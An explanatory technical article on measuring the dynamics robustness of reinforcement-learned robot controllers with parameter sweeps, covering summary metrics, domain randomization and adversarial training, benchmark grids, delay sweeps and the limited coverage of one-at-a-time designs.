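# Measuring the Dynamics Robustness of Reinforcement-Learned Controllers with Parameter Sweeps

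## What a parameter sweep measures

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to earn more in later attempts. For walking robots and similar machines, most trials happen in a physics simulator because trials on hardware are slow and tend to break things. No simulator copies the machine exactly. The simulated masses are estimates, the simulated friction is a simplification, and the real machine changes as it wears or picks up a load. A parameter sweep is the usual way to test how a controller behaves when the physics differs from the physics it learned in. The tester changes one physical number in the simulator, such as the mass of the robot's torso, runs the finished controller at a series of values, and plots how well it does at each. If performance stays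 high across those values, the controller is commonly called "robust".

### The control loop and the family of simulators

A common test case is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, describes a body of four parts joined by three hinges. At every time step the controller receives eleven numbers, the positions and velocities of the parts, and sends back three torques. The simulator then computes how the body moves next and the reward. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) rewarded forward speed, subtracted a small penalty for large torques, and added a bonus of 1 for staying up. Each episode ran for 1,000 steps or until the torso dropped too low.

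The policy, π, maps observations to actions, and the return is the total reward in an episode. The robot gets no more reward after it falls, so a slight change in the physics can remove most of the return if it makes the robot fall.

Change the torso mass and the same program becomes a slightly different simulator. Rajeswaran and colleagues made this explicit by treating the simulator as a family of models, one for each list of physical parameters. In their Hopper the list held torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia; actuator strength or delay could go into it as well. Write θ for such a list. A sweep estimates the expected return

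J(π, θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ],

where the r's are the rewards in an episode under dynamics θ. The symbol E stands for an average over random starting positions, randomness in the policy's actions and any noise in the simulator. (Theoretical work usually discounts, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Rajeswaran and colleagues report the plain sum in their tests.) The policy does not receive θ as an input. It has to cope without being told how heavy the robot is.

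The nominal model is the simulator at reference values θ₀, usually those used in training. Whoever claims robustness chooses the uncertainty set Θ, which contains every θ the claim is meant to cover. In the three-parameter Hopper set of Zouitine and colleagues, friction and torso mass each run from 0.1 to 3.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0. The reference torso mass is 3.53, so the nominal robot has a heavier torso than any robot in the set. The definition allows this, but it means that robustness over Θ does not imply robustness around the training model.

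A robustness curve plots J against one entry of θ while every other entry stays at its nominal value. A one-at-a-time sweep of three parameters gives three such curves. They cover three straight lines that cross at θ₀ in the three-dimensional parameter space, and the sweep does not measure J anywhere off those lines.

### How testers run a sweep

1. Train the policy, in the plainest case with every parameter at its nominal value. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used the stock masses of a public task library, 3.53 for the Hopper's torso.
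2. Freeze it. Learning stops, and the policy's weights stay the same for the whole test.
3. Choose the parameters, the range and the spacing. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, multiplied the Hopper's gravity by 0.9 and 1.1, then by wider pairs out to 0.6 and 1.4, and did the same with the gearing of its actuators.
4. Run a batch of episodes at each value and average the returns, which gives an estimate of J at that θ. Chen and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition.
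5. Repeat with policies from other training seeds, the random numbers that start a training run. Chen and colleagues used five seeds, Zouitine and colleagues ten, and Pinto and colleagues fifty per task.
6. Plot the averages against the parameter, usually with a band for the spread.

Averaging over episodes reduces the effect of chance in a single run. Averaging over seeds mixes different controllers, so the resulting curve describes the training method more than any one controller. Suppose that at some mass four of five policies return 3,000 and the fifth falls early and returns 500. The curve passes through 2,500, which none of the policies attains, and the machine will run only one of them. Such a split is realistic, since Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of training runs on a two-legged walking task produce a stable gait.

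The band also needs careful reading because papers define it differently. Rajeswaran and colleagues shade the region between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns, while Pinto and colleagues plot standard deviations.

### Four summaries of the same returns

Curves are awkward to rank, so authors reduce J to a single number. There are four common ways to do it.

- The average over the set is the mean of J(π, θ) when θ follows some distribution over Θ, often a uniform one.
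- The worst-case return is the lowest J(π, θ) for any θ in Θ. It concerns expected returns, so a single unlucky episode can still come out lower.
- The average of the worst fraction, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of J over the worst share ε of the dynamics. With ε = 1 it equals the average over the set, and as ε shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.
- The width is the length of the parameter range in which J stays at or above a threshold. For the Hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues note that a return above 2,500 roughly corresponds to moving forward for the whole episode without falling, which makes 2,500 a natural choice.

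These can disagree about which of two policies is better. Here are made-up returns for two Hopper policies at five torso masses:

| Torso mass (multiple of nominal) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 900 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 2,400 |
| Policy B | 1,500 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 2,600 | 1,400 |

Policy A has the better average, 2,560 against 2,160, and the better CVaR over the worst two masses of the five, 1,650 against 1,450. Policy B has the better minimum, 1,400 against 900, and the greater width, since it reaches 2,500 at every tested mass from 0.8 to 1.2 and A only from 1.0 to 1.2. Both of B's advantages depend on the tester's choices. With a threshold of 2,400, A has the greater width, and if the test leaves out the lightest robot, A's minimum rises to 2,400, well above B's.

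Real policies also differ in this way. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested Hopper policies on a grid of models. One policy, trained to maximize average return, had a mean return of 3,224 and a 10th percentile of 1,354. Another, trained on the worst tenth of its episodes, had a mean of 3,063 and a 10th percentile of 2,848. Its mean was about 5% lower than the first policy's, and its 10th percentile was roughly twice as high.

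Unlike the other summaries, the worst-case return is bounded from only one side by a finite test. Ignoring sampling error, the lowest return at the tested points is never below the true minimum over Θ, but it may be far above it. Computing the true minimum can be hard even with a complete mathematical description of the problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that for a fixed policy and a general convex uncertainty set, deciding whether the worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time method is known. The proof converts the problem of deciding whether a network contains a closed tour through every node into a question about worst-case return. That result covers very general sets of dynamics. A box with two or three physical parameters is much simpler, and a fine grid may well come close to its minimum.

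### Parameters that change during an episode

So far θ has stayed fixed within each episode, but real parameters can change during one, as when a robot picks up a load or walks from carpet onto tile. A complete description of a sweep therefore includes what Chen and colleagues call a resampling rule, which determines whether a value stays fixed throughout, holds for one episode, or changes at every step. The theoretical literature calls fixed dynamics "static" and dynamics that may change at each step "dynamic".

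How cautious a robust policy becomes depends on how fast the parameters may change. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum with an uncertain mass and rod length. If both may take any value at every step, the pendulum can be heavy at one step and light at the next, and a policy that guards against this will be needlessly cautious. The paper proposes limiting how much the parameters θ change per step, ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ L, which suits slow processes such as wear.

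A sweep over fixed values can miss a failure that appears only when the values change over time. Grand-Clément gives an example with two positions, left and right, and a reward of 1 for every step on which the system stays where it is. One kind of dynamics always sends the system left, and the other always sends it right. If the system starts on the left with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the leftward dynamics give a return of 10, the rightward dynamics give 9, and no fixed blend of the two gives less than about 5. But if the two alternate, rightward first, the system moves at every step and the return is zero.

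A frozen policy's weights do not change, but a policy that uses past observations can still infer the dynamics during an episode. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a reward, and the hidden dynamics determine which. Without memory, a policy gets the best guarantee by choosing at random every time. With memory, it can try one action, see the result, and choose correctly from then on, as long as the dynamics stay fixed. If they may change before each choice, choosing at random again gives the best guarantee. A policy with memory may therefore do well in a fixed-parameter sweep partly because the parameters do not change during an episode.

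### Domain randomization and adversarial training

Many of the policies that researchers put through sweeps come from training methods meant to produce robustness, and two approaches dominate.

In domain randomization, the simulator draws a new θ from chosen ranges at the start of each training episode, and the learning algorithm maximizes the average return over the draws. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this objective does not specifically optimize the worst case or the lower percentiles. A sweep inside the training ranges also means something different for such a policy, because it has already trained on robots much like the ones in the test.

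Adversarial training adds an opponent that disturbs the robot during training. In RARL, by Pinto and colleagues, the opponent is a second learned policy that pushes on the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two policies, holding one fixed while the other improves. On the Hopper, the opponent pushes on the foot, and a limit on its force sets the difficulty. RARL assumes that errors in the model act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a force at the contact point against the direction of motion. The analogy is looser for mass, since no push on the foot exactly reproduces a heavier torso, so a mass sweep of a RARL policy partly tests the assumption itself. Other methods, such as M2TD3, let the opponent choose θ directly from the uncertainty set.

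Each approach tends to do well on the summary it optimizes. Across the five locomotion tasks of Zouitine and colleagues, domain randomization had the best average over the set and M2TD3 had the best worst-case score overall, though the spread between seeds was often too wide to rank the methods. RARL beat ordinary training in the worst case but did worse on average. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) lists the familiar complaints about both approaches: unstable training and narrow, local robustness for adversarial methods, and inefficient or overly cautious policies for domain randomization.

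### From tested dynamics to untested ones

A sweep estimates J(π, θ) at a handful of points, but a claim of robustness covers all of Θ. Inferring robustness from a sweep therefore requires an assumption about how J behaves at the unmeasured points.

Interpolating between two neighbouring points on a curve assumes that J changes gradually between them. Grand-Clément gives some support for this assumption by proving that, in a model with finitely many states, the discounted return varies continuously with the transition probabilities, so dynamics that are close enough have similar returns. But continuity alone does not determine how close the dynamics must be, and for a robot that can fall, they may need to be very close. The Hopper policies that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained at a single torso mass became unstable at even slightly different masses. The number of test points a set needs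 depends on how quickly J changes and on the number of parameters.

Predicting performance away from the swept lines requires an assumption about how parameter changes combine, as well as the assumption that performance changes gradually along each line. For example, one might assume that the harm from a heavier torso and the harm from a slippery floor roughly add up, but a one-at-a-time sweep contains no data on combinations. The real machine may also match no θ at all, because it has flexing parts or sensor faults that the simulator leaves out. In that case, even complete knowledge of J over Θ would not be enough to predict its behaviour.

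## One-parameter sweeps in published experiments

In the early years of deep reinforcement learning, researchers usually trained a policy in one simulator and reported its return in that same simulator. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still described this as common practice. They compared several algorithms by training return, and then again in simulators with added noise or altered parameters such as the robot's mass. Choosing an algorithm by its return at the nominal parameters led to the wrong choice for the altered simulators, which is the basic reason to run a sweep.

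Pinto and colleagues had already published a template for such tests in 2017, and some papers from 2026 still use their choice of parameters.

### The 2017 experiment

Pinto and colleagues wanted to show that RARL, which trains a policy against a learned opponent, produces policies that tolerate changed physics. They compared it with TRPO, a standard learning algorithm that RARL also uses internally. Both methods used the same network size and number of training iterations, so the opponent was the main difference.

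The researchers used five simulated tasks: a pole balanced on a cart (InvertedPendulum), a two-dimensional two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a three-link body in a thick fluid (Swimmer), a two-dimensional one-legged hopper (Hopper), and a two-dimensional two-legged walker (Walker2d). They trained fifty policies per task, a large number even by current standards, so they could report more than an average. They sorted the policies by return and plotted the whole ranking, which shows how many training runs produced a usable controller.

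The mass sweep changed the mass of the pole on the cart and the mass of the torso on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The friction sweep covered only those three robots, since friction does not affect the other two tasks. In both sweeps the RARL policies kept more of their return than the TRPO policies, whose return dropped sharply once friction differed from its training value. Neither method was trained with altered masses or friction, so neither had an advantage in that respect.

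Pinto and colleagues left Swimmer out of both sweeps because changing mass or friction hardly affected the swimming policies. This is a reasonable way to save space when comparing two methods, because two flat curves would not show a difference between them. However, it means the published curves come only from tasks on which the parameters matter, and a reader who wants to know how often learned controllers are sensitive to mass is missing the result for one of the five tasks.

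Pinto and colleagues also varied mass and friction together for the Hopper and HalfCheetah, and plotted the returns as a heatmap with one parameter on each axis. RARL scored higher at most combinations. For Walker2d, they plotted the two separate curves but no heatmap.

Pinto and colleagues also froze each trained policy, trained a new opponent against it, and measured the return while that opponent pushed on the robot. RARL again did better than TRPO, which they attributed to RARL having trained against similar opponents. The TRPO policies had not encountered such pushes before. The result shows that RARL can handle the kind of disturbance it trained on, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar physics than the mass and friction curves are.

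### How later papers reuse the mass sweep

Mass is still a common parameter to sweep, but papers change it in different ways. Pinto and colleagues changed only the torso's mass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, scaled the masses of the robot's bodies, the simulator's term for its separate rigid parts. A heavier torso raises the Hopper's centre of mass, while scaling every part by the same factor leaves it where it was. Both tests produce a plot labelled "mass", but they follow different lines through the parameter space, so a policy could do well on one and badly on the other.

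You, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a typical recent sweep in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*. Their method rewards a policy for moving in regular, predictable patterns, on the theory that such movement is less easily upset. They multiplied body mass by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 on eight tasks, with 20 seeds and 30 episodes per run. Averaged over the tasks, their method had the best scores when the change in mass was small.

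That average mixes robustness with the method's advantage at the unchanged mass. On a task where the Hopper must stand upright, the method scored 933 with the mass unchanged, against 683 for SAC, the standard algorithm it builds on. It could therefore lose 250 points to a change in mass and still match an undisturbed SAC policy. You et al. divided every score by the best method's score on that task, which makes tasks comparable but doesn't remove this advantage. Dividing each curve by its own value at the unchanged mass would show how fast each method declines. Only this slope measures robustness in the narrow sense, though a user who must pick one controller may well care more about the height of the curve.

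Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the Hopper's torso mass and friction because Pinto and colleagues had done so. They state that this rules out picking the parameters that make their own method look best. Their method takes a trained policy and, at every step, plans ahead with a learned model of the robot, assuming that each predicted state will turn out somewhat worse than expected.

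The precaution works only where the copied choices apply. Their other task, Reacher, is a small arm with no torso, so they had to choose the parameters themselves and took joint damping and gear ratio. Copying which parameters to vary also doesn't determine how far to vary them.

With five seeds and 20 episodes per policy, the method reduced the loss of return in all the single-parameter sweeps and in tests that changed two parameters at once. Herremans and colleagues also ran the same planner without the pessimistic assumption to see whether planning alone explained the gain. On Reacher, it explained a good part of it. On the Hopper, they also used the torso-mass sweep to study the setting that controls how much worse than predicted the planner assumes the next state will be. Performance stayed stable for values from 0.045 to 0.075 and fell at 0.12. Sweeps used this way help show why a method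 works, and the exact range of masses matters less.

Sometimes a sweep yields no useful comparison. Wang and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trials of its own. They ran their mass test on three groups of tasks and compared their method with plain imitation of the data. In one group, AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and is rewarded only for arriving. Every method's score fell to nearly zero in the AntMaze test, including the imitation baseline's. Their method averages about 66 points on the unaltered mazes, on a scale where higher is better, so the tasks are feasible without the perturbation. Wang and colleagues published the plot but declined to interpret it because they considered this combination of perturbation and scoring uninformative for the task.

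Neither Swimmer nor AntMaze clearly separates the methods, because the policies barely responded to the change on Swimmer and all failed on AntMaze. AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, so a robot that gets most of the way scores the same as one that falls at the start. A finer measure, such as distance covered, might have shown a difference between the methods.

### The RobustRLlib grid

Each of these papers tests a few methods in its own way, so their curves are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues built RobustRLlib partly to fix this. Their main test covers 20 algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and 6 standard, and uses a fixed list of 220 altered conditions, each of which changes a single factor. Half of the conditions are for algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator and half are for offline algorithms, so each algorithm is tested under 110 conditions.

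Locomotion tasks account for 144 of the 220 conditions in the list. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have three factors (gravity, the robot's morphology and the gearing of its actuators) with eight values each, which makes 72 conditions, and all 72 appear in both halves of the list. The remaining conditions cover driving, maze navigation, a reaching arm, a robot hand that opens a door, and a lunar lander.

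To compare mild changes with severe ones, Chen and colleagues sorted each factor's values into four levels by distance from nominal. A few rows show how much the levels differ between tasks.

| Task and factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity (change from nominal) | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Car racing, surface friction (× nominal) | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 |
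| Door-opening hand, latch friction (× nominal) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Point maze (offline), actuator gear (× nominal) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lunar lander, wind (newtons) | 5, 10 | 15 | 20 | 25, 30 |

A level gives a rank only within one factor on one task, so "Level 4" can mean 40% more gravity or a twentieth of the normal actuator gearing.

The scores need a common scale as well. If R is a policy's average return on a task, its normalized score is

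S = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are reference returns fixed for each task. On the Hopper these are about −20 for random actions and 3,234 for an expert, so one point is worth roughly 33 units of return.

The robust methods as a group led the standard ones by 10.3 points at level 1 and by 5.1 at level 4. Both groups got worse as the changes grew, and the robust group stayed ahead at every level. Chen and colleagues fairly present this as evidence that robust methods help throughout. But between level 1 and level 4 the robust group also lost 5.2 points more than the standard group did. Part of this may be arithmetic, because two groups that both fall towards zero have to converge. Even so, the robust group's advantage shrank as conditions got harder, whereas the word "robust" might suggest that it would grow.

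The training settings may be another part of the explanation. On the three locomotion tasks, the domain-randomization method DR-SAC trained with gravity, morphology and gearing drawn between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. The test varies the same three factors, and level 1 lies exactly at the edge of the training range, so only levels 2 to 4 test DR-SAC on values outside that range. Two of the robust methods, both variants of an algorithm called ATLA, also trained for about five million steps, while PPO, the standard algorithm they build on, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept the training budgets published for ATLA, which is defensible, but some of the lead may come from longer training.

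A smaller set of 22 conditions on the Hopper varies the way a change arrives. In one condition the actuator gearing sits at 0.8 for the whole episode, in another it slides from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps, and in a third it cycles between 0.8 and 1.2. Other conditions add sensor noise, disturbed actions, pushes or delay. Among the methods that learn by interaction, DR-SAC led on changed dynamics and on delayed execution, even though its training had included no delay. ATLA-SA, a method built to resist disturbed observations, led on observations and also on disturbed actions. So the kind of disturbance a method was designed for was only a partial guide to where it did best, and the only way to find out was to test each kind separately. (Chen and colleagues also ran scenarios that combine several disturbances, which belong with the experiments on simultaneous changes.)

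### Delay sweeps

Experimenters can sweep gravity or mass by overwriting a number in the physics engine before an episode starts. The engine has no such number for delay, so they have to add code between the policy and the simulator to create one.

For delayed actions, this machinery is a buffer, a queue of commands. At each control step the policy adds its newest command to the back of the queue, and the simulator executes the one at the front. If aₜ is the command chosen at step t and d is the delay in steps, the robot executes

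uₜ = a₍ₘₐₓ₍ₜ₋d, ₀₎₎.

With a delay of d = 2 steps, the robot executes a₀ at steps 0, 1 and 2 because no earlier action exists. At step 3 it executes a₁, which the policy chose two steps earlier, when the robot was in a different posture. Each later action is also based on a posture from two steps earlier. If the policy receives only the current positions and velocities, it also has no information about which commands are still waiting in the queue.

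Testers count action delay in whole control steps because one command enters the buffer and one leaves it at every step. This unit can mislead because the length of a step depends on the robot. In Chen and colleagues' set-ups, a step lasts 8 milliseconds on the Hopper, about 17 on an arm that opens a drawer, and 20 on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. A four-step delay is therefore 32 milliseconds on the Hopper and 80 on the humanoid. Readers need the step length to compare a delay curve with delays measured on a real machine.

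Chen and colleagues vary the observation delay in steps finer than the interval between readings by interpolating between stored, time-stamped readings. Suppose the simulator stores a reading every 8 milliseconds and the tester wants a 3-millisecond delay. At 16 milliseconds, the policy should see the reading from 13 milliseconds, so it receives three-eighths of the reading taken at 8 milliseconds plus five-eighths of the one taken at 16. In a related test, they vary how long the simulator holds each command before accepting the next, which imitates a controller that runs at an uneven rate.

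The nominal delay is usually zero, and delays can't be negative, so a delay curve extends in only one direction from the nominal model. Multiplying zero by 0.9 or 1.1 still gives zero, so testers have to choose delays in absolute terms, which requires some idea of the delays in real hardware.

Benchmarks were slow to include delay. The Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published in 2020, tested it along with other practical difficulties. Of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare, they credit only this suite with testing latency.

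The newer results suggest that delay was worth studying. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest method from each half of the library on the Hopper with a delay of one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), drawn anew for each episode. The delay lowered the score by about two-thirds. Their explanation is that a late command makes a balancing robot fall, whereas in other tasks it might only slow the movement. On the humanoid, they tested delays from 20 to 80 milliseconds and counted the episodes in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds. The two policies with the highest returns did so in about a quarter of episodes.

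Some controllers add a delay of their own because they take time to compute each action. With a planning horizon of 20 steps, the planner of Herremans and colleagues needs about 0.09 seconds per decision for the Hopper on a fast graphics card, or roughly eleven of the Hopper's control steps. This delay has no effect in simulation, because the simulation pauses until the planner has finished. On a physical robot, the command would arrive about eleven steps late unless the planner ran faster or less often. Herremans and colleagues report the timings, but their sweeps over mass and friction cannot measure the effect of this delay.

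### Learned and programmed controllers under the same changes

So far every controller in these tests has been a neural network. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement-learned policies with ordinary programs written by AI coding agents (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Each agent had one hour to write a controller and could not use neural networks or gradient-based learning. The same grader tested the programs and the policies on the same random starts.

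Wei and colleagues tested the Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated humanoid with a 20% heavier torso, 30% lower friction, 20% weaker motors and 10% stronger gravity. They also tested the humanoid with pushes. They score each change as a separate scenario, which implies that they applied the physical changes one at a time. However, they applied measurement noise and a one-step command delay together. The humanoid's ordinary policy succeeded in only 5% of episodes under noise and delay, but this result can't show which of the two caused the failures.

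The test also differs from the earlier ones in what it measures. It sets a task, such as moving 3 metres forward without falling, and requires

Pr(success | θ) ≥ 0.9 for every θ in the list,

where the list holds the nominal model and each changed one. A controller cannot make up for falling on a slippery floor by doing very well in low gravity, as it could if the test averaged the returns. The scores also belong to single controllers, with no averaging over seeds.

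An ordinary Hopper policy from a public collection failed this test: it stayed upright in 62%, 0%, 0% and 100% of episodes under the four changes. A policy trained with domain randomization also failed, while the agents' programs passed in six of nine sessions. On Walker2d and the humanoid, the domain-randomized policies passed, and the agents' programs passed in all nine sessions on Walker2d and six of nine on the humanoid. When the humanoid also had to walk faster and reach 90% of the ordinary policy's return, the programs passed in two of nine sessions and domain randomization failed. Under pushes of 100 newtons, however, a domain-randomized policy passed with 95%, and none of the nine programs passed.

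These comparisons need some caution because each reinforcement-learning policy has a single result from a single seed, while the agents had nine attempts at each task. The agents' instructions also listed the perturbations, and the domain-randomized policies had trained on them.

The most useful data come from controllers that had not prepared. Wei and colleagues took the programs that agents had written for speed and return alone, and ran them through the same changes afterwards. These are the success rates for four Walker2d controllers, the last of which is an older and slower reference design:

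| Controller | Nominal return | Heavier torso | Lower friction | Weaker motors | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, tuned by search | 5,265 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rhythm generator | 4,679 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| SIMBICON | 4,429 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SIMBICON, reference design | 3,254 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SIMBICON is a textbook walking scheme that moves through a few target poses and corrects the balance at each. All four controllers walk well in the nominal simulator. The controller with the highest return fails under every change, while the one with the lowest return passes them all. The two in between have similar returns but different weaknesses, and only one of them tolerates a heavier torso.

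Wei and colleagues took seventeen controllers designed only for speed and return and re-ran them on the three robots. With motors 20% weaker, sixteen of the controllers failed every episode. A plausible reason is that a fast gait uses most of the available torque, so a weaker motor cannot complete the movement. A tester who varied only mass and friction, as Pinto and colleagues did, would have missed this weakness.

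A rate of 1.00 in this table is based on 16 episodes. Wei and colleagues show that if all n episodes succeed, the true failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n) with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this bound is 7% after 40 successes in a row, 17% after 16, and 45% after 5. The bound for five episodes mattered in practice because the agents could check their work on five visible starts. In 42 of the 115 unsuccessful sessions, the program reached the required 90% on those starts and then failed on the 40 hidden ones.

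### Why testers change one parameter at a time

The plainest reason for using one-parameter sweeps is that they require little computation. Chen and colleagues' grid tests a Hopper policy under 24 altered conditions, with 20 episodes per condition and at most 1,000 steps per episode. The total is at most 480,000 steps, compared with one to five million for training the policy, and the test involves no learning. Adding another factor with eight values adds 160 episodes.

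The results are also easy to read. A plot of return against torso mass has a physical quantity on its horizontal axis, so an engineer who knows the payload's weight can look up the return at that weight. Few other robustness tests allow this. The limit on an opponent's force, for example, doesn't correspond to anything a user of the robot would normally measure.

A sweep also gives a fair comparison at test time. Chen and colleagues evaluate every method with the same seed, so all methods face the same starts under the same change, and a difference between two curves is less likely to be due to chance. Training can still be unequal, as the ATLA budgets show, but equal test conditions remove one large source of disagreement between papers.

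The strongest argument for changing one parameter at a time is probably that it helps identify the cause of a failure. If two runs differ only in motor strength and the robot falls in one of them, the difference in motor strength explains the fall, and the designer knows what to fix or measure more carefully on the machine. When five parameters change together, any of them could be responsible. Chen and colleagues keep their single-disturbance tests separate from the combined ones for this reason, to see what each method is good at.

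What the tester learns in this way is the sensitivity to each parameter around the nominal model. The number should come with its two sides apart. For parameter i and a change of size h, one can report the drop on each side,

J(θ₀) − J(θ₀ + h·eᵢ) and J(θ₀) − J(θ₀ − h·eᵢ),

where eᵢ means that only parameter i changes. The usual estimate of a slope, the difference between the two outer returns divided by 2h, can hide a problem. A policy that has specialised in its training physics tends to have its peak there, and if it loses 1,000 on either side of the peak, the estimated slope is zero.

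A sweep can use a reference point other than the nominal model. In the drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues moved one factor beyond its training range while the others kept varying at random within theirs. This still gives one number per factor. That number is harder to attribute to a single change, but it applies to a robot whose other parameters are also slightly off, as they would be on a real machine.

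A sweep's usefulness depends largely on its range. Most papers choose round percentages, but measurements can be a better guide. For one test, of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a task description into robot movements, Chen and colleagues first checked logs from the real robot. They found an execution delay of 83 milliseconds, which is the second of the four levels they tested. Readers can therefore locate the real robot on the delay curve and see how much longer a delay the tests covered.

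## How much of the parameter space a sweep covers

Each parameter in a robustness claim adds a dimension to the uncertainty set Θ but only one line to a one-at-a-time sweep, so the untested part of Θ grows quickly with the number of parameters. Whether this matters depends on how the return behaves away from those lines.

### Counting runs

Suppose a tester picks k parameters and tries m values of each, including the nominal one. Call each batch of episodes at one θ a run. The sweep needs one run at the nominal model and m − 1 more for each parameter, so the total is

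1 + k(m − 1).

A full grid, which tries every combination of m values for each of k factors, needs mᵏ runs. For the Hopper's three factors in RobustRLlib, with eight altered values each plus the default, the sweep takes 25 runs and the grid would take 729, which is feasible. With k = 8 and m = 11, the sweep takes 81 runs and the grid would take 214,358,881. At 20 episodes per run and up to 1,000 steps per episode, this sweep uses about 1.6 million simulator steps, roughly as many as one training run. The grid would use about 4.3 trillion steps, which would take about fifty days at a million steps per second.

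A tester can also run a grid on every pair of parameters, with the others at their nominal values. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair adds 10 × 10 runs to the sweep, bringing the total to 2,881. These runs would find any failure that requires changing two parameters, but could miss one that requires changing three.

### The geometric argument

Specialists in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, have long objected to one-at-a-time designs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof that these designs are inefficient. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) repeat the argument in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*.

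1. Rescale each parameter so that its range runs from −½ to ½, with the nominal value at 0. Θ becomes a cube with volume 1.
2. At every point of the sweep, at most one coordinate differs from 0, and by no more than ½. So every point lies within a distance of ½ from the centre.
3. All the points therefore lie in the ball of radius ½, which touches the faces of the cube and misses its corners.
4. The ball's share of the cube's volume is πᵏᐟ² / (2ᵏ Γ(k/2 + 1)), where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. This share shrinks towards zero as k grows.

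| Parameters (k) | Sweep runs (m = 11) | Grid runs (m = 11) | Share of volume in the ball | Share in the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 121 | 0.785 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 31 | 1,331 | 0.524 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 51 | 161,051 | 0.164 | 0.0083 |
| 8 | 81 | 214,358,881 | 0.016 | 0.000025 |
| 10 | 101 | 25,937,424,601 | 0.0025 | 0.0000003 |

Saltelli and colleagues conclude from the figure for ten parameters that a one-at-a-time design leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ball's share of the space a very generous upper bound on the fraction explored, since the test points form a cross that fills hardly any of the ball.

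The last column of the table uses a tighter shape, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the test points. The hull is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. With k parameters it fills 1/k! of the cube, so with eight parameters nearly all of Θ lies outside the hull, where predicting the return means extrapolating.

### Objections to measuring by volume

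The ball is an arbitrary choice. If distance meant the largest change in any single parameter, the points within ½ of the centre would fill the whole cube, and the share would be 100% for every k. The test points have no volume, and neither do the 214 million points of the full grid. So the figure of 0.0025 can't measure how much a test explores.

A better measure of coverage is the greatest distance from an untested θ to the nearest tested one. For a sweep, the farthest points are the corners of the cube, at a distance of √(k − 1)/2. With eight parameters this is 1.32, more than two and a half times the largest change in the sweep. With the 11-value grid, the greatest distance is only about 0.14. This measure supports Saltelli and Annoni's conclusion that sweeps leave most of the parameter space unexplored, without relying on the volume of a ball.

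The more serious objection is that a region's volume doesn't measure its importance. Changing mass or friction hardly affected the Swimmer policies of Pinto and colleagues. Adding five such parameters to a set of three cuts the ball's share of the volume from 0.524 to 0.016, although the sweep misses nothing new. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) addresses this with the "effective dimension", roughly the number of inputs that account for nearly all the variation in the output. If the return depends on only two of ten parameters, the tester has a two-dimensional problem. But a flat curve in a one-at-a-time sweep doesn't prove that a parameter is harmless, because that parameter might matter once another has changed.

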